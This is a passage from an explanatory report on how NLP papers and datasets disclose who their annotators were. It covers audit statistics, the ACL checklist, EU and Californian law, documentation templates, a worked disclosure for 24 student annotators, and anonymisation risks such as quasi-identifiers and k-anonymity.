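A search for words like "annotator" is more likely to find papers that emphasise their annotation. To measure the effect, the researchers also drew 3,000 papers at random from the same venues and years, and found annotation tasks in 1,085 of them. They compared how often each answer on the form occurred in the two samples. The statistically significant differences averaged 5.2 percentage points. The largest differences were 16 points in one direction and 18 in the other.

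A 5-point gap hardly matters for a detail that 86% of tasks include, but would matter a great deal for one that 7% include. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that their reporting rates may be higher than those of NLP papers as a whole, since researchers who mention annotators in an abstract are probably more likely to describe them. Six of the 34 search terms also refer to crowdworkers or crowdwork platforms, so the sample may contain too many crowdsourced tasks. The changes over time are more reliable than the rates themselves, because the researchers used the same search for every year.

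### Which demographics do papers report?

The table shows the share of tasks for which papers reported each attribute. The second education row is calculated from the audit's published counts.

| Attribute | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| National origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |
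| Education, as published | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Education, minus tasks with highly expert annotators | 3.0% | 9.8% |

Reporting of annotators' age and gender has grown about eightfold or more, from almost nothing. In absolute numbers, the papers gave ages for 6 tasks in the first period and 138 in the second. The number of tasks with reported political orientation rose from one to 14.

Education's unusually high figure comes mostly from a coding rule. Gemini was instructed to mark education as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as having specialised knowledge, on the assumption that someone must have assessed their qualifications. A paper that mentions "three medical experts" therefore counts, even if it contains nothing about their degrees.

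The audit classed annotators as highly expert for 147 tasks in the first period and 708 in the second. Subtracting these from the tasks with education reported leaves 23 and 186, or 3.0% and 9.8% of all tasks. These are minimum figures, because some papers must have stated their experts' degrees. Excluding the expert tasks altogether gives 3.7% and 15.6% of the remaining tasks. Reporting of education improved by either method, but nearly three-quarters of the published rise comes from the growing share of expert tasks.

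The figure for annotators' expertise has a similar weakness. Kunilovskaya and colleagues list expertise among the best-reported details, at 86.5% of tasks. But that figure includes 1,061 tasks that they judged to need no special knowledge, for which a paper didn't have to mention expertise. The other tasks counted, for which papers described some level of expertise, make up about 47% of all tasks.

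The audit also counts country of residence leniently, accepting an indirect clue such as a job at an American university. Its form has no field for race or ethnicity, so it can't show how often papers report the attribute behind many of the group differences found in toxicity labels. It also doesn't cover attitudes other than political ones, such as whether annotators think hate speech is harmful.

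Low percentages are not always a failing, since readers don't need to know the age of a linguist who marks the verbs in a sentence. The audit found that papers on socially charged language reported demographics somewhat more often than others, but even among these, fewer than 35% stated whether the annotators were native speakers.

Fuller disclosure is possible in about one paragraph. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce an example from Haber and colleagues (2023), who had 14 people label online attacks in the languages of Indonesia and Malaysia. Eleven annotators were Indonesian, two were Malaysian and one preferred not to say. Ten were women, eight were under 30 and six were in their thirties. The example also lists their ethnicities, in their own words, and how well they knew English, Indonesian and Malay.

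### Crowdworkers and other annotators

The share of tasks done by crowdworkers fell from 46.7% in 2018–2021 to 25.0% in 2022–2025, even though the number of crowdsourced tasks in the sample rose from 358 to 476. Over the same period, tasks done by other named groups, such as students, experts and hired assistants, quadrupled from 247 to 1,009.

The shift away from crowdworkers complicates comparisons between older and newer benchmarks. If a toxicity dataset from 2019 has different labels from one made in 2024, the difference might come from changes in public attitudes or in who did the labelling. A researcher would need the demographics of both annotator pools to investigate, and would rarely have them for either.

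Papers now report some other details more often. They give the total number of annotators for 68% of tasks, up from 50%, and a specific rate of pay for 32%, up from 18%. The share of tasks with guidelines that someone else could use doubled to 40%. However, papers give the number of annotators per item for 63% of tasks, down from 69%. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether a gold label reflects a vote among five people or one person's opinion.

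### Did the 2022 checklist help?

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences, introduced a Responsible NLP Checklist in 2022 to prompt researchers to reflect on their data, annotation and ethics. Reporting was better after 2022 than before, but the timing alone doesn't show that the checklist caused the improvement.

But a steady trend would produce the same pattern. If the share of papers reporting some detail rose by 3 percentage points every year, the average for 2022–2025 would be 12 points above the average for 2018–2021 even if nothing special happened in 2022. To separate the two, Kunilovskaya and colleagues fitted an interrupted time series:

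score = a + bt + cP + d(t × P)

Here t is the year, and P is 0 before 2022 and 1 from then on. The coefficient b is the yearly improvement before the checklist, c is any jump when it arrived, and d is the change in the yearly improvement afterwards.

Scores had been climbing since 2018, rose modestly in 2022, and then improved more slowly than before. The researchers found no evidence that the checklist produced a substantial immediate improvement.

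The checklist may still have helped. The earlier trend covers only four years, and progress might have slowed even more without a checklist. The ACL based its checklist on one that NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, introduced in 2021, so some researchers may have changed their habits before the ACL's version appeared. The conferences also adopted the ACL's version at different times. A comparison with similar conferences that had no checklist would be more informative, but the audit doesn't include one.

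Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that the checklist may have made reporting more uniform, because scores at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP became more alike after 2022. The evidence is weak, because ACL and NAACL had started with much lower scores than EMNLP, and the gap was already narrowing before the checklist existed.

### Model evaluations disclose less than datasets

Papers document annotation better when it is used to build a dataset than when it is used to evaluate a model's output. This gap lasted all eight years. Papers on model evaluation more often left out how the researchers recruited, paid and trained annotators, and how they checked the labels.

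The audit tested this with a regression that predicted whether a paper reported at least one of four things: annotator training, an agreement statistic, the removal of poor labels, or a method for settling disagreements. Tasks meant to create a dataset were substantially more likely to meet this standard, and the purpose of the task mattered much more than the year of publication. Part of the gap may be justified, because if people rate a chatbot's fluency from 1 to 5 and the researchers average the ratings, there are no disagreements to settle. But reporting of recruitment and pay showed the same pattern, and averaging the ratings is no reason to omit those details.

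This is probably because annotation is the main product of a dataset paper, while a paper about a new model may give it only a few lines near the end. Yet that annotation often supports the claim that the new model is better. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also suspect that researchers sometimes evaluate their own models without disclosing that they were the annotators.

This gap matters more as model evaluation grows. Evaluation made up about 55% of the tasks from 2022 to 2025. Its growth doesn't explain why overall scores levelled off after 2022, though, because scores for dataset creation levelled off too. The weak documentation of evaluations is a particular problem for safety, because this kind of annotation is used both to measure a model's failure rate and to check an LLM judge against human judgement.

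### Hate speech datasets

Hate speech datasets are a fairer test of disclosure than NLP datasets as a whole, because few people would argue that annotators' backgrounds are irrelevant to labelling hate speech. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and other online abuse in 36 languages. For 78 of them (58%), the makers reported no annotator demographics.

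| Attribute reported | Datasets | Share of 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 33 | 24% |
| Gender | 33 | 24% |
| Language | 32 | 24% |
| Education | 18 | 13% |
| Nationality or other location | 18 | 13% |
| Income, profession or similar | 10 | 7% |
| Sexual orientation | 6 | 4% |
| Political leanings | 3 | 2% |

These datasets disclosed age, gender and political leanings more often than the papers in the audit, which suggests that researchers report some attributes more when background is likely to affect the labels. They disclosed location no more often, at 13% compared with 14.7% for country of residence in the audit's later period. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the survey covers only datasets, which the audit found to be better documented than model evaluations, and it counts each dataset once instead of counting tasks.

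The attributes that dataset makers report most often are not necessarily the most useful. Only three datasets include annotators' political leanings, although Sap and colleagues found that conservative politics predicted ratings of anti-Black posts better than race or gender did. Many of these datasets contain attacks on gay or transgender people, but the documentation for only six shows how many annotators were gay or bisexual.

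Wang, Caines and Hutchings are particularly concerned about crowdsourced datasets. Researchers often choose a large crowd to capture a range of opinions, but a large crowd can still consist mostly of similar people, and readers can't check this without demographic data. Aggregation can also hide differences between groups. The makers of 48 datasets settled disagreements by simple majority, and those of nine datasets discarded items on which annotators disagreed. If they also didn't report demographics, outsiders can't find out whether these methods excluded one group's views more often than another's.

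The survey mainly covers public datasets. Companies' private moderation data may be documented better or worse, but outsiders are even less able to check.

### What the law requires

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law on AI training data requires developers to disclose annotators' demographics. The AI Act comes closest, in its rules for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring, education and credit decisions.

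*Article 10*, which the European Commission publishes online as amended in July 2026, sets standards for the data used to train, validate and test these systems, so it would cover a benchmark that a developer used for testing. Developers must follow appropriate practices for annotation, labelling and aggregation, state their assumptions about what the data measure, and look for biases that could lead to discrimination. The article contains nothing specific about who the annotators are.

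Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires data to be sufficiently representative, but this mainly concerns the people on whom the system will be used. If a company trained a tool to score job interviews using recruiters' ratings as labels, the interviews would have to represent the applicants, but the recruiters wouldn't have to represent any particular group. A regulator could still argue that the company can't examine the ratings for bias, as Article 10 also requires, without knowing who gave them. That reading is plausible, but a company that never recorded the recruiters' backgrounds could reply that Article 10 doesn't explicitly require such records.

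The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the technical documentation that developers of high-risk systems must prepare, including "labelling procedures" where relevant. A developer could arguably satisfy that requirement by describing the guidelines and the majority vote, without describing the annotators. The documentation is meant for public authorities and the organisations that certify high-risk systems, so a researcher who wants to reuse the data might never see it.

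These duties don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms the new date and puts the start of other high-risk rules in 2028. The regulation left Article 10's list of data practices unchanged. It also let somewhat larger companies provide the Annex IV information in a simplified form, as small and medium-sized ones already could.

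The amendment also added Article 4a, which lets developers process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. This could help a company compare labels from annotators of different ethnic groups, but it doesn't require developers to publish the annotators' demographics.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This duty applies from 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025). The summary covers the content and its sources, so a provider can complete it without describing the people who labelled any of it.

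California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets online. As enacted, the summary must describe the types of labels but not the people who assigned them. A developer could comply by listing the comment labels "toxic" and "harmless", without disclosing that every annotator came from the same university course.

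## What should the documentation say?

Neither EU nor Californian law requires developers to disclose annotators' demographics, so dataset makers largely decide for themselves what to publish. Researchers have proposed several standard documentation forms. Some include detailed questions about annotators but others hardly mention them, so a dataset maker can complete a well-known form without disclosing much about who labelled the data.

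### What the existing forms cover

Data statements give the most detail on annotators' backgrounds. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed them as written descriptions to accompany every language dataset. The annotator section covers age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training. It also covers whoever wrote the guidelines, whose views can matter more than the annotators' when the instructions are prescriptive. *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major, 2021) added the number of annotators and their proficiency in the language of the data.

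One of Bender and Friedman's sample statements shows how much these details can reveal. It describes about 19,000 English tweets that crowdworkers and 16 experts labelled for hate speech. The researchers chose the experts for their understanding of intersectional feminism, which examines how sexism, racism and other disadvantages combine. Thirteen of the experts were women. Only one gave English as a native language, and most of the others were Danish speakers. Someone who read only that "experts" labelled the tweets would not know these details, or that about 23% of the tweets were reactions to an Australian TV show.

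The experts' income figures add up to only 14 people. Readers can spot this gap because the statement gives counts. For the 1,065 crowdworkers, the statement gives only where they mainly lived and says that no other information was available.

Datasheets are broader but cover annotators in much less detail. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its properties and recommended uses. Their questions range from why the dataset was made to who will maintain it. One covers who took part in data collection, with students and crowdworkers among the sample answers, and how much they were paid. "Students, at €15 an hour" would be a complete answer, without any demographic information. The question about age and gender groups concerns the people the data describe, not the annotators.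 Gebru and colleagues suggest that makers of language datasets may want to add annotators' native language or socioeconomic status.

This limits what a rule requiring datasheets could achieve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every training dataset have a datasheet before it enters a registry. A dataset could meet that condition even if nobody outside the project knew the annotators' ages, nationalities or first languages.

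*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) lists 25 questions specifically about crowdsourced annotation. Several cover matters that the other forms leave out, such as whether the dataset's makers favoured or screened out certain perspectives, and whether the annotator pool includes the communities that a model would affect. But none asks for the number of annotators, in total or per item. The paper's worked example, an imaginary dataset of 20,000 tweets, answers every question without giving either number.

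Gutiérrez and colleagues completed the same form for their video experiment. Under "Selecting annotators", they answered "No" to the question about perspectives that would be harmful to include. They had excluded people from cultures very different from Spain's, but mentioned this under a question about risks to annotators. Someone who read only the answers about selection would learn that all the annotators were Spanish, but not that the researchers had excluded others. A question such as "Whom did you exclude, and why?" would be harder to answer with "no". After trying out their own questions with product teams at two large technology companies, Gebru and colleagues reworded them to discourage yes-or-no answers.

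Data Cards are dataset summaries that teams build from templates. *Data Cards* (2022) encourages teams to customise them, so the amount of detail about annotators depends partly on the team. Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. Its responsible-AI extension has separate fields for annotator demographics and the number of labels per item, so software could search for toxicity datasets with at least five annotators per comment. A dataset's maker could still enter only "students" in the demographics field. Makers can also combine formats. *TraceML* (2026), a dataset about machine learning development, has both a datasheet and Croissant metadata.

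In their 2026 audit of NLP papers, Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that, for every annotation task, papers report recruitment, the number of annotators and items, annotators per item, training, language proficiency, expertise, pay, quality control and access to the guidelines. For subjective or socially charged tasks, they also recommend reporting relevant background, such as age, gender, country of origin, country of residence and political orientation.

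| Detail about annotation | Data statements (2021) | Datasheets | CrowdWorkSheets | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender and ethnicity | Yes | No | Pool totals, if available | Age and gender, for subjective tasks |
| Language proficiency | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Pay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of annotators | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Annotators per item | No | No | No | Yes |
| How individual labels became gold labels | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
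| Disagreement between groups | No | No | Yes | No |

None of the four has a field for how many annotators from each group labelled each item. Without these counts, readers can't tell whether a group in the annotator pool influenced a particular gold label.

### Which labels to release

Documentation is more useful when readers can check it against the labels themselves. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguish four levels of release:

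- one aggregated label for each item
- the share of annotators who chose each label
- each annotator's own labels, without names
- each annotator's own labels, together with facts about their background.

Suppose six annotators label two comments, and each comment gets three votes for toxic and three for not toxic. Aggregated labels would hide both ties. The share of toxic votes, 50% for each comment, would show them. Individual labels could also show that the same three people called both comments toxic, and background information could show that those three were the only women.

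Dataset makers need to give each annotator an arbitrary ID number so that researchers can include the annotator intercepts that changed the conclusions about POPQUORN.

Before recruiting annotators, dataset makers also need to decide how much detail about annotators' demographics they will release. In the imaginary worked example by Díaz and colleagues, the makers tell annotators about steps to prevent their answers from being linked to their demographics, but later release every answer with the annotator's demographics attached, in categories broad enough that nobody has a unique profile. A real annotator might reasonably object to this change.

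### What a reader needs to check

To decide whether a benchmark's gold labels suit a new purpose, a user has to compare the annotators with the people whose judgement matters and find out how the annotators' answers became gold labels. The table lists the fields needed to do this. "Subjective" covers any task on which informed people could reasonably disagree, and "safety" covers harm ratings, preference comparisons and human checks of LLM judges.

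| Field | What to report | Which datasets need it |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Whose judgement the labels should represent | All |
| Recruitment | Where annotators came from, entry tests, and how many people the makers rejected, removed or lost | All |
| Pool size | Number of annotators, and how many labels each gave | All |
| Pool composition | Counts for each relevant demographic attribute or attitude | Subjective, safety |
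| Attributes not collected | Which ones, and why | Subjective, safety |
| Language and expertise | First languages or proficiency, and relevant knowledge or experience | All |
| Training and pay | What annotators practised, who gave feedback, and hourly earnings | All |
| Annotators per item | The usual number and the range | All |
| Group coverage | How many items had no annotators, one, or several from each relevant group | Subjective, safety |
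| Instructions | The full text with examples, who wrote it, and any model suggestions that annotators saw | All |
| Aggregation | The voting rule, ties, adjudication and discarded items | All |
| Agreement | Overall agreement; for subjective and safety tasks, also within and between groups | All with several annotators per item |
| Known limits | Missing groups, uses to avoid, and the dates of annotation | All |

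Reporting pool composition can't replace reporting group coverage. Suppose group B makes up 20% of a pool and every comment gets five labels. If the dataset's makers assign one group B annotator to each comment, group B labels every comment but can never outvote the other annotators. If they instead have group B alone label a fifth of the comments, it decides every gold label for those comments and none for the rest. In both cases the pool has the same composition and group B gives 20% of the labels, but the gold labels could differ greatly.

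Agreement within and between groups helps to separate general inconsistency from a difference in views. Researchers can adapt Krippendorff's alpha for this:

α_AB = 1 − D_AB / D_e

D_AB is the average disagreement between an annotator from group A and one from group B on the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, calculated as usual for the whole pool. If alpha is 0.5 within each group but only 0.1 between them, each group is fairly consistent, but the two often read the same items differently. Someone who saw only the overall figure could mistake this for careless work. In Díaz and colleagues' imaginary dataset of tweets, the overall kappa is only 0.25, but many demographic groups agree well internally and differ from the majority.

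If an LLM did some of the labelling, the documentation should cover both the model and the people who checked its labels. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting the exact model version, prompts, decision rules, settings and validation method. For *TraceML*, GPT-5.4-mini labelled some of the 151,088 versions of code, and the researchers used these to train two much smaller models to label the rest. They then checked a sample by hand. The documentation should therefore cover all three models and the people who did the checking.

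### Do factual tasks need demographic data?

Researchers have found differences between groups of annotators even on tasks with right answers, such as reading comprehension and drawing boxes around vehicles. The null results for gender from Biester and colleagues give some support to the common objection that annotators' backgrounds don't matter on such tasks.

For most factual tasks, expertise and language are more useful to report than age or gender. But expertise doesn't always make labels more accurate. Díaz and colleagues cite research in which medical experts were more likely than non-experts to mark a text as stating a medical relationship when it didn't. The experts already knew the relationship was real, so they read it into the text. Someone who saw only "medical experts" in the documentation would probably assume their labels were better.

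*They Are Not the Same* (2026), a paper on the causes of emotions, gives a good description of its annotators' role. They were trained members of the research team, chosen for their familiarity with the task and not paid per item. A reader can see from this that they knew the definitions well but weren't independent of the project. The description doesn't cover their backgrounds, which might matter because people could disagree about what caused someone's anger.

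If dataset makers aren't sure whether a task is factual, they can ask people from different backgrounds to label a small sample and explain their answers. If many disagreements remain after the explanations, the makers should treat the task as subjective.

### Categories that don't travel between countries

Demographic categories can be too crude to explain much, and their meaning can vary between countries. Caste may affect how annotators in India judge insults but would mean little on a form in Poland, and "Asian" covers different groups in British and American usage. A single list of ethnicities used worldwide would give tidy but misleading counts.

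Bender and colleagues recommend demographic categories and definitions that suit the place where the annotators live. They want dataset makers to list the actual categories instead of writing something like "all races", and to give the dates of annotation because categories change over time. Makers should also disclose whether annotators described themselves or someone else estimated their attributes.

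The benchmarks that Biester and colleagues studied show why the source of gender data matters. For the news headlines, the dataset's creator, who knew the six annotators, supplied their genders. For natural language inference, annotators typed their own answers, and the researchers had to group entries such as "WOMAN" and "FEMALLE". The analysis left out the few people whose answers didn't fit either "male" or "female". A table with only two gender categories would not show who supplied the data, how answers were grouped, or that anyone was left out.

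Local categories make datasets from different countries harder to compare, but makers can reduce this difficulty by also asking about the annotator's connection to the subject of the items. "Are you, or is anyone in your close family, a refugee?" means much the same in Warsaw and Toronto, and it is more relevant to the Warsaw comment than a broad ethnic category. Díaz and colleagues describe a similar approach in an imaginary dataset. Its makers recruit in several regions and can't easily set targets for ethnic diversity, so they look for people with experience of online harassment instead.

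### When to leave an attribute out

A long list of demographic fields could push researchers to collect sensitive information they don't need. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against this, even though low reporting rates are one of their main complaints. They want dataset makers to report what is relevant to interpreting the labels, but not to collect sensitive data when that would be unnecessary, unsafe or unethical. Annotators who depend on the work may also feel unable to refuse a question about their religion or sexuality.

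Biester and colleagues consider it responsible to collect no more personal information than a project needs. They also point out that if information is not collected, nobody can later check whether a group was missing from the annotator pool or whether its absence affected a model. Both points are right, so dataset makers need a reason for each attribute they collect or leave out.

A good reason for asking annotators about a characteristic is to make a specific comparison between groups. For example, the maker of a dataset of comments about immigration might want to know whether immigrants find more of them toxic than other people do. That would justify a question about migration but not one about sexual orientation. The reverse would probably be true for comments about gay people. Makers should treat attitudes the same way, because annotators' politics and beliefs about hate speech have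 predicted some labels better than their race or gender has.

Five annotators from a group are too few for a reliable comparison, but readers can still see from their number how little of that group's judgement the dataset contains. Dataset makers can ask annotators about group membership, let them skip the question, and publish only the total for the pool. Bender and colleagues recommend publishing totals rather than individual profiles, and ranges when the pool is small. This advice conflicts with releasing each annotator's labels alongside their background, which would allow more research but make annotators easier to identify.

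Díaz and colleagues also warn that recruiting marginalised people for their perspective can exploit them. An annotator may share painful personal knowledge with a company for a few cents and never benefit from the product. If the documentation reports pay alongside the composition of the annotator pool, readers can see what the dataset's makers offered in return.

If dataset makers leave an attribute out, they should say so. "We did not ask about religion" makes clear that annotators can't be compared by religion, whereas silence could also mean that the makers asked but didn't publish the answers. Bender and colleagues insist that missing information is no reason to abandon a data statement.

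### A disclosure for 24 students

Imagine a dataset of forum comments with labels from 24 students. Its documentation could contain the following text:

> The dataset contains 2,400 English comments about immigration from the student forum of an Irish university. The labels should represent what students who use the forum consider toxic. In March 2026, 26 psychology students at the university volunteered after an email to their course. Two withdrew after seeing sample comments, and the other 24 had a 30-minute introduction and earned €16 an hour. Fifteen annotators were women and nine were men, all aged 19 to 23. All were fluent in English, and 18 spoke it as a first language. Five had moved to Ireland or had a parent who did ("migrant background"). Fifteen placed themselves on the political left, six in the centre and three on the right. The researchers did not ask about religion or ethnicity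 because they expected groups too small to compare. Each annotator labelled 300 comments. Three randomly chosen annotators gave their own opinion of each comment, using the definition in the published instructions, and the majority answer became the gold label. No annotator with a migrant background labelled 1,152 of the comments, one labelled 1,011, and two or three labelled 237. Annotators with a migrant background called 31% of their comments toxic, compared with 22% for the others. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.38 overall, 0.43 among annotators without a migrant background and 0.30 between the two groups. The annotators included no older students and none from other courses. The release includes individual labels under random ID numbers, but not each annotator's background.

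The usual alternative is a sentence such as "annotators were students and data were anonymised". The table compares what readers can learn from each.

| Reader's question | Usual sentence | Fuller disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Who were the annotators? | Students | 24 psychology students aged 19 to 23 at one university |
| Whose judgement should the labels represent? | No answer | Students who use the forum |
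| Who is missing from the pool? | No answer | Older students, other courses and two people who withdrew |
| How did votes become gold labels? | No answer | Majority of three |
| How many comments did someone with a migrant background judge? | No answer | 1,248 of 2,400 |
| Did the groups label differently? | No answer | Yes, 31% toxic against 22% |
| Can researchers reanalyse individual labels? | No answer | Yes, but not by background |
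| Did Muslim students read the comments differently? | No answer | Nobody can tell, because the researchers didn't ask about religion |
| Whose data did the makers anonymise? | Unclear | The annotators' |

The last row is easy to overlook. "Data were anonymised" could mean that the makers removed names from the comments, the annotators' records or both. It also leaves open whether someone could still recognise an annotator.

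Unlike the usual sentence, the fuller disclosure would give a careful developer a reason to collect more labels. Suppose the university wants a filter that protects immigrant students from abuse. Students with a migrant background could outvote the others on at most 237 comments, about 10% of the dataset, and had no say on 1,152 comments, or 48%. The developer could pay more students from that group to label those 1,152 comments before using the dataset as a test.

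The gap between 31% and 22% still needs caution, because the 31% is an average over only five people. If one of them had called 60% of comments toxic and the other four had averaged about 24%, the group's average would still be 31%. Readers can't check this because the release doesn't link labels to annotators' backgrounds, but the dataset's makers could add a sentence giving the range of the five annotators' rates.

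### How much work is it?

The strongest practical objection is the burden on dataset makers. Gebru and colleagues accept that datasheets take time, require changes to existing workflows and may expose an organisation to legal risk. They expect makers to write datasheets only if the task fits into their usual work.

Planning makes disclosure much easier. In the disclosure above, a short program could calculate coverage, labelling rates and agreement from the table of labels if the researchers had asked about migration at the start. If they hadn't, they might never be able to get that information. When Biester and colleagues contacted the research teams behind 23 papers about annotators' details, 16 replied, and most of those had neither collected demographics nor considered it.

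Leaving details out also creates work for readers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that extracting and agreeing on the details of 72 annotation tasks took about €6,300 of staff time, or nearly €90 per task. Clearer papers would have avoided some of that cost.

Gebru and colleagues don't want dataset creators to automate datasheets, because answering the questions should make them think about their choices. That is a good argument for explaining those choices by hand, such as why a student pool suits the dataset's purpose. It doesn't apply to counting how many comments had an annotator from each group, which software can do more reliably.

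Longer documentation forms may not produce better information about annotators. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that public documentation was most complete on a dataset's uses and purpose, and least complete on how its makers had collected and processed the data. A general requirement to publish documentation could therefore add many pages about a dataset's purpose but little about who labelled it.

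Strict requirements could also do harm. Bender and Friedman imagine the ACL making standardised data statements compulsory in 2028. Conferences then reject papers from regions with little experience of the process, and other researchers reuse old datasets because they can copy the existing statements. This is a thought experiment, but both reactions are plausible. Bender and Friedman would prefer wide voluntary use before any standard, with mentors to help newcomers. Conferences could also start by requiring only the fields that every dataset needs, and accept "not collected" with a reason as a complete answer to the rest.

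## What does anonymising annotators protect, and what does it conceal?

Dataset makers who write that they anonymised their annotators could mean any of four things. Suppose a lab has a file where each row contains a comment, one annotator's label for it, and that annotator's name, platform account number, age, gender and ethnicity.

| Practice | What it protects | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
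| Removing names | Casual readers can't see who the annotators were | No useful analysis |
| Replacing account numbers with random IDs | Nobody can look up the account number elsewhere | Recognising the same annotator in two datasets |
| Dropping demographic attributes | Sensitive facts stay private, and annotators are harder to recognise | Comparing groups |
| Publishing only pool totals or gold labels | Nobody can see how a particular person labelled | Finding out who disagreed with whom, or giving annotators their own baselines in a regression |

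None of these practices makes the labels less biased, because the lab deletes data only after the annotators have finished. If young annotators labelled the Warsaw comment toxic and older ones would not have, deleting the age column leaves the gold label unchanged and makes the bias harder to find.

Promising annotators anonymity before they start could affect their labels by easing the pressure to give the expected answer. But deleting names from the public file doesn't remove that pressure if the client still sees who gave each label.

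Publishing only gold labels conceals the most. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* examined how well individual annotators agreed with the majority vote in datasets that included individual labels. In an emotion dataset with 82 annotators, 27 had a kappa below 0.3 with the gold labels for disgust. Random IDs were enough to discover this. In a sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators, the average kappa with the gold labels was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a difference that could be found only with demographic data. The gap is small, and the significance test seems to count about 2,400 observations, more than there were annotators, so it may overstate the certainty.

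Few datasets allow such checks. Only one of the five datasets with many annotators each in *You Are What You Annotate* (2023), a paper on modelling annotators, had public demographic data. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos say the same shortage limits their analysis of polarised ratings.

### Account numbers

An account number can identify an annotator even when no name is given. *Mechanical Turk is not anonymous* (Lease, 2013) announced that researchers had found a way to learn private information about some Mechanical Turk workers. Clients knew each worker only by a 14-character code, which Amazon also used for everything else that person did on its site, according to UT Austin News' *Amazon’s Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All* (2013). Most people assumed the code was anonymous, but a web search for it often led to the worker's product reviews and wish lists, and sometimes to their name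 and photograph. Amazon told Lease that it was unlikely to stop linking the code to workers' other activity on the site.

Searching for a worker's code may no longer work for every worker. *Anonymizing MTurk WorkerIDs*, an undated blog post by psadil, describes a search for the writer's own code that found nothing, though the writer hadn't been a worker for long. Replacing the codes is so easy that dataset makers have no good reason to publish the originals.

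Researchers can still give each annotator a baseline when IDs are random. The main problem for analysis comes when someone combines two datasets, because a person who worked on both will look like two people. The lab also has to decide whether to keep the list that links random IDs to accounts. Destroying it protects annotators from a leak, but then the lab can't find the labels of someone who later wants them deleted.

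### Quasi-identifiers and k-anonymity

A combination of ordinary facts can identify someone even without a name or account number. *Privacy, ethics, and data access* (Lundberg, Narayanan and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic demonstration. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, took medical records without names and matched them by date of birth, sex and postal code to voter registration records, which had names. Sweeney then mailed the governor of Massachusetts a copy of his own medical records. By Sweeney's estimate, those three facts are enough to single out about 87% of people in the US.

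Date of birth, sex and postal code are quasi-identifiers, meaning attributes that identify nobody alone but may do so together. A common way to measure the danger is k-anonymity. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers that occurs in it belongs to at least k people:

k = min n(q)

where n(q) is the number of people with combination q. If k is 1, at least one person has a unique profile.

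Imagine a panel of nine annotators from three countries, with one man and two women from each.

| Attributes published for each annotator | Resulting groups | k |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Three people from each country | 3 |
| Gender | Three men and six women | 3 |
| Country and gender | One man and two women from each country | 1 |

Publishing only gender or only country leaves every annotator in a group of at least three, but publishing both singles out each man. A colleague who knew that one of these men had worked on the project could then read every judgement he made, although a stranger would learn only that a man from a particular country had made them.

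The women can be identified too. Each knows her own labels, so she can tell which of the two rows for women from her country belongs to the other. If both women called a comment harmless, anyone who knows that one of them took part learns how she labelled it, even without knowing which row is hers. A higher k wouldn't prevent this if everyone in a group gave the same label.

When calculating k, dataset makers must count people instead of rows. *WELD* (2025), a dataset of emotions in a small workplace team, reports a smallest group of 8, above the common threshold of 5. But it appears to use each person's own ID as one of the attributes that define its groups. If so, the 8 are records of one person, and the figure is little help in judging whether that person could be recognised. The same mistake would be easy to make with annotations. If each man on the panel labelled 3,000 comments, his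 combination of country and gender would appear in 3,000 rows but still belong to one person.

Large pools can also contain annotators whose combination of demographics is unique. Ten age groups, three genders, five ethnic groups and four levels of education make 600 possible combinations, more than twice the number of annotators who rated offensiveness in POPQUORN. The models that Orlikowski and colleagues trained could therefore use an unusual combination as if it were an ID number. In the sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators, gender alone singled out the one non-binary annotator, and only two annotators were Middle Eastern.

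People from groups that are rare in an annotator pool are the easiest to recognise, and a researcher studying missing perspectives would most want to see their labels.

### Attributes by country team

*GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used a panel exactly like the imaginary one. Nine annotators labelled 9,600 YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, first for whether a comment referred to gender and then for whether the reference was positive, negative or neutral. Each country had one man and two women, who labelled all 3,200 of its comments.

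Koch and colleagues kept the individual labels but described the annotators' demographics only by country team, because the panels were so small that individual profiles could have identified people. Readers can learn that the Kenyan team had one member in their twenties and two in their thirties, but not whether the youngest was the team's only man.

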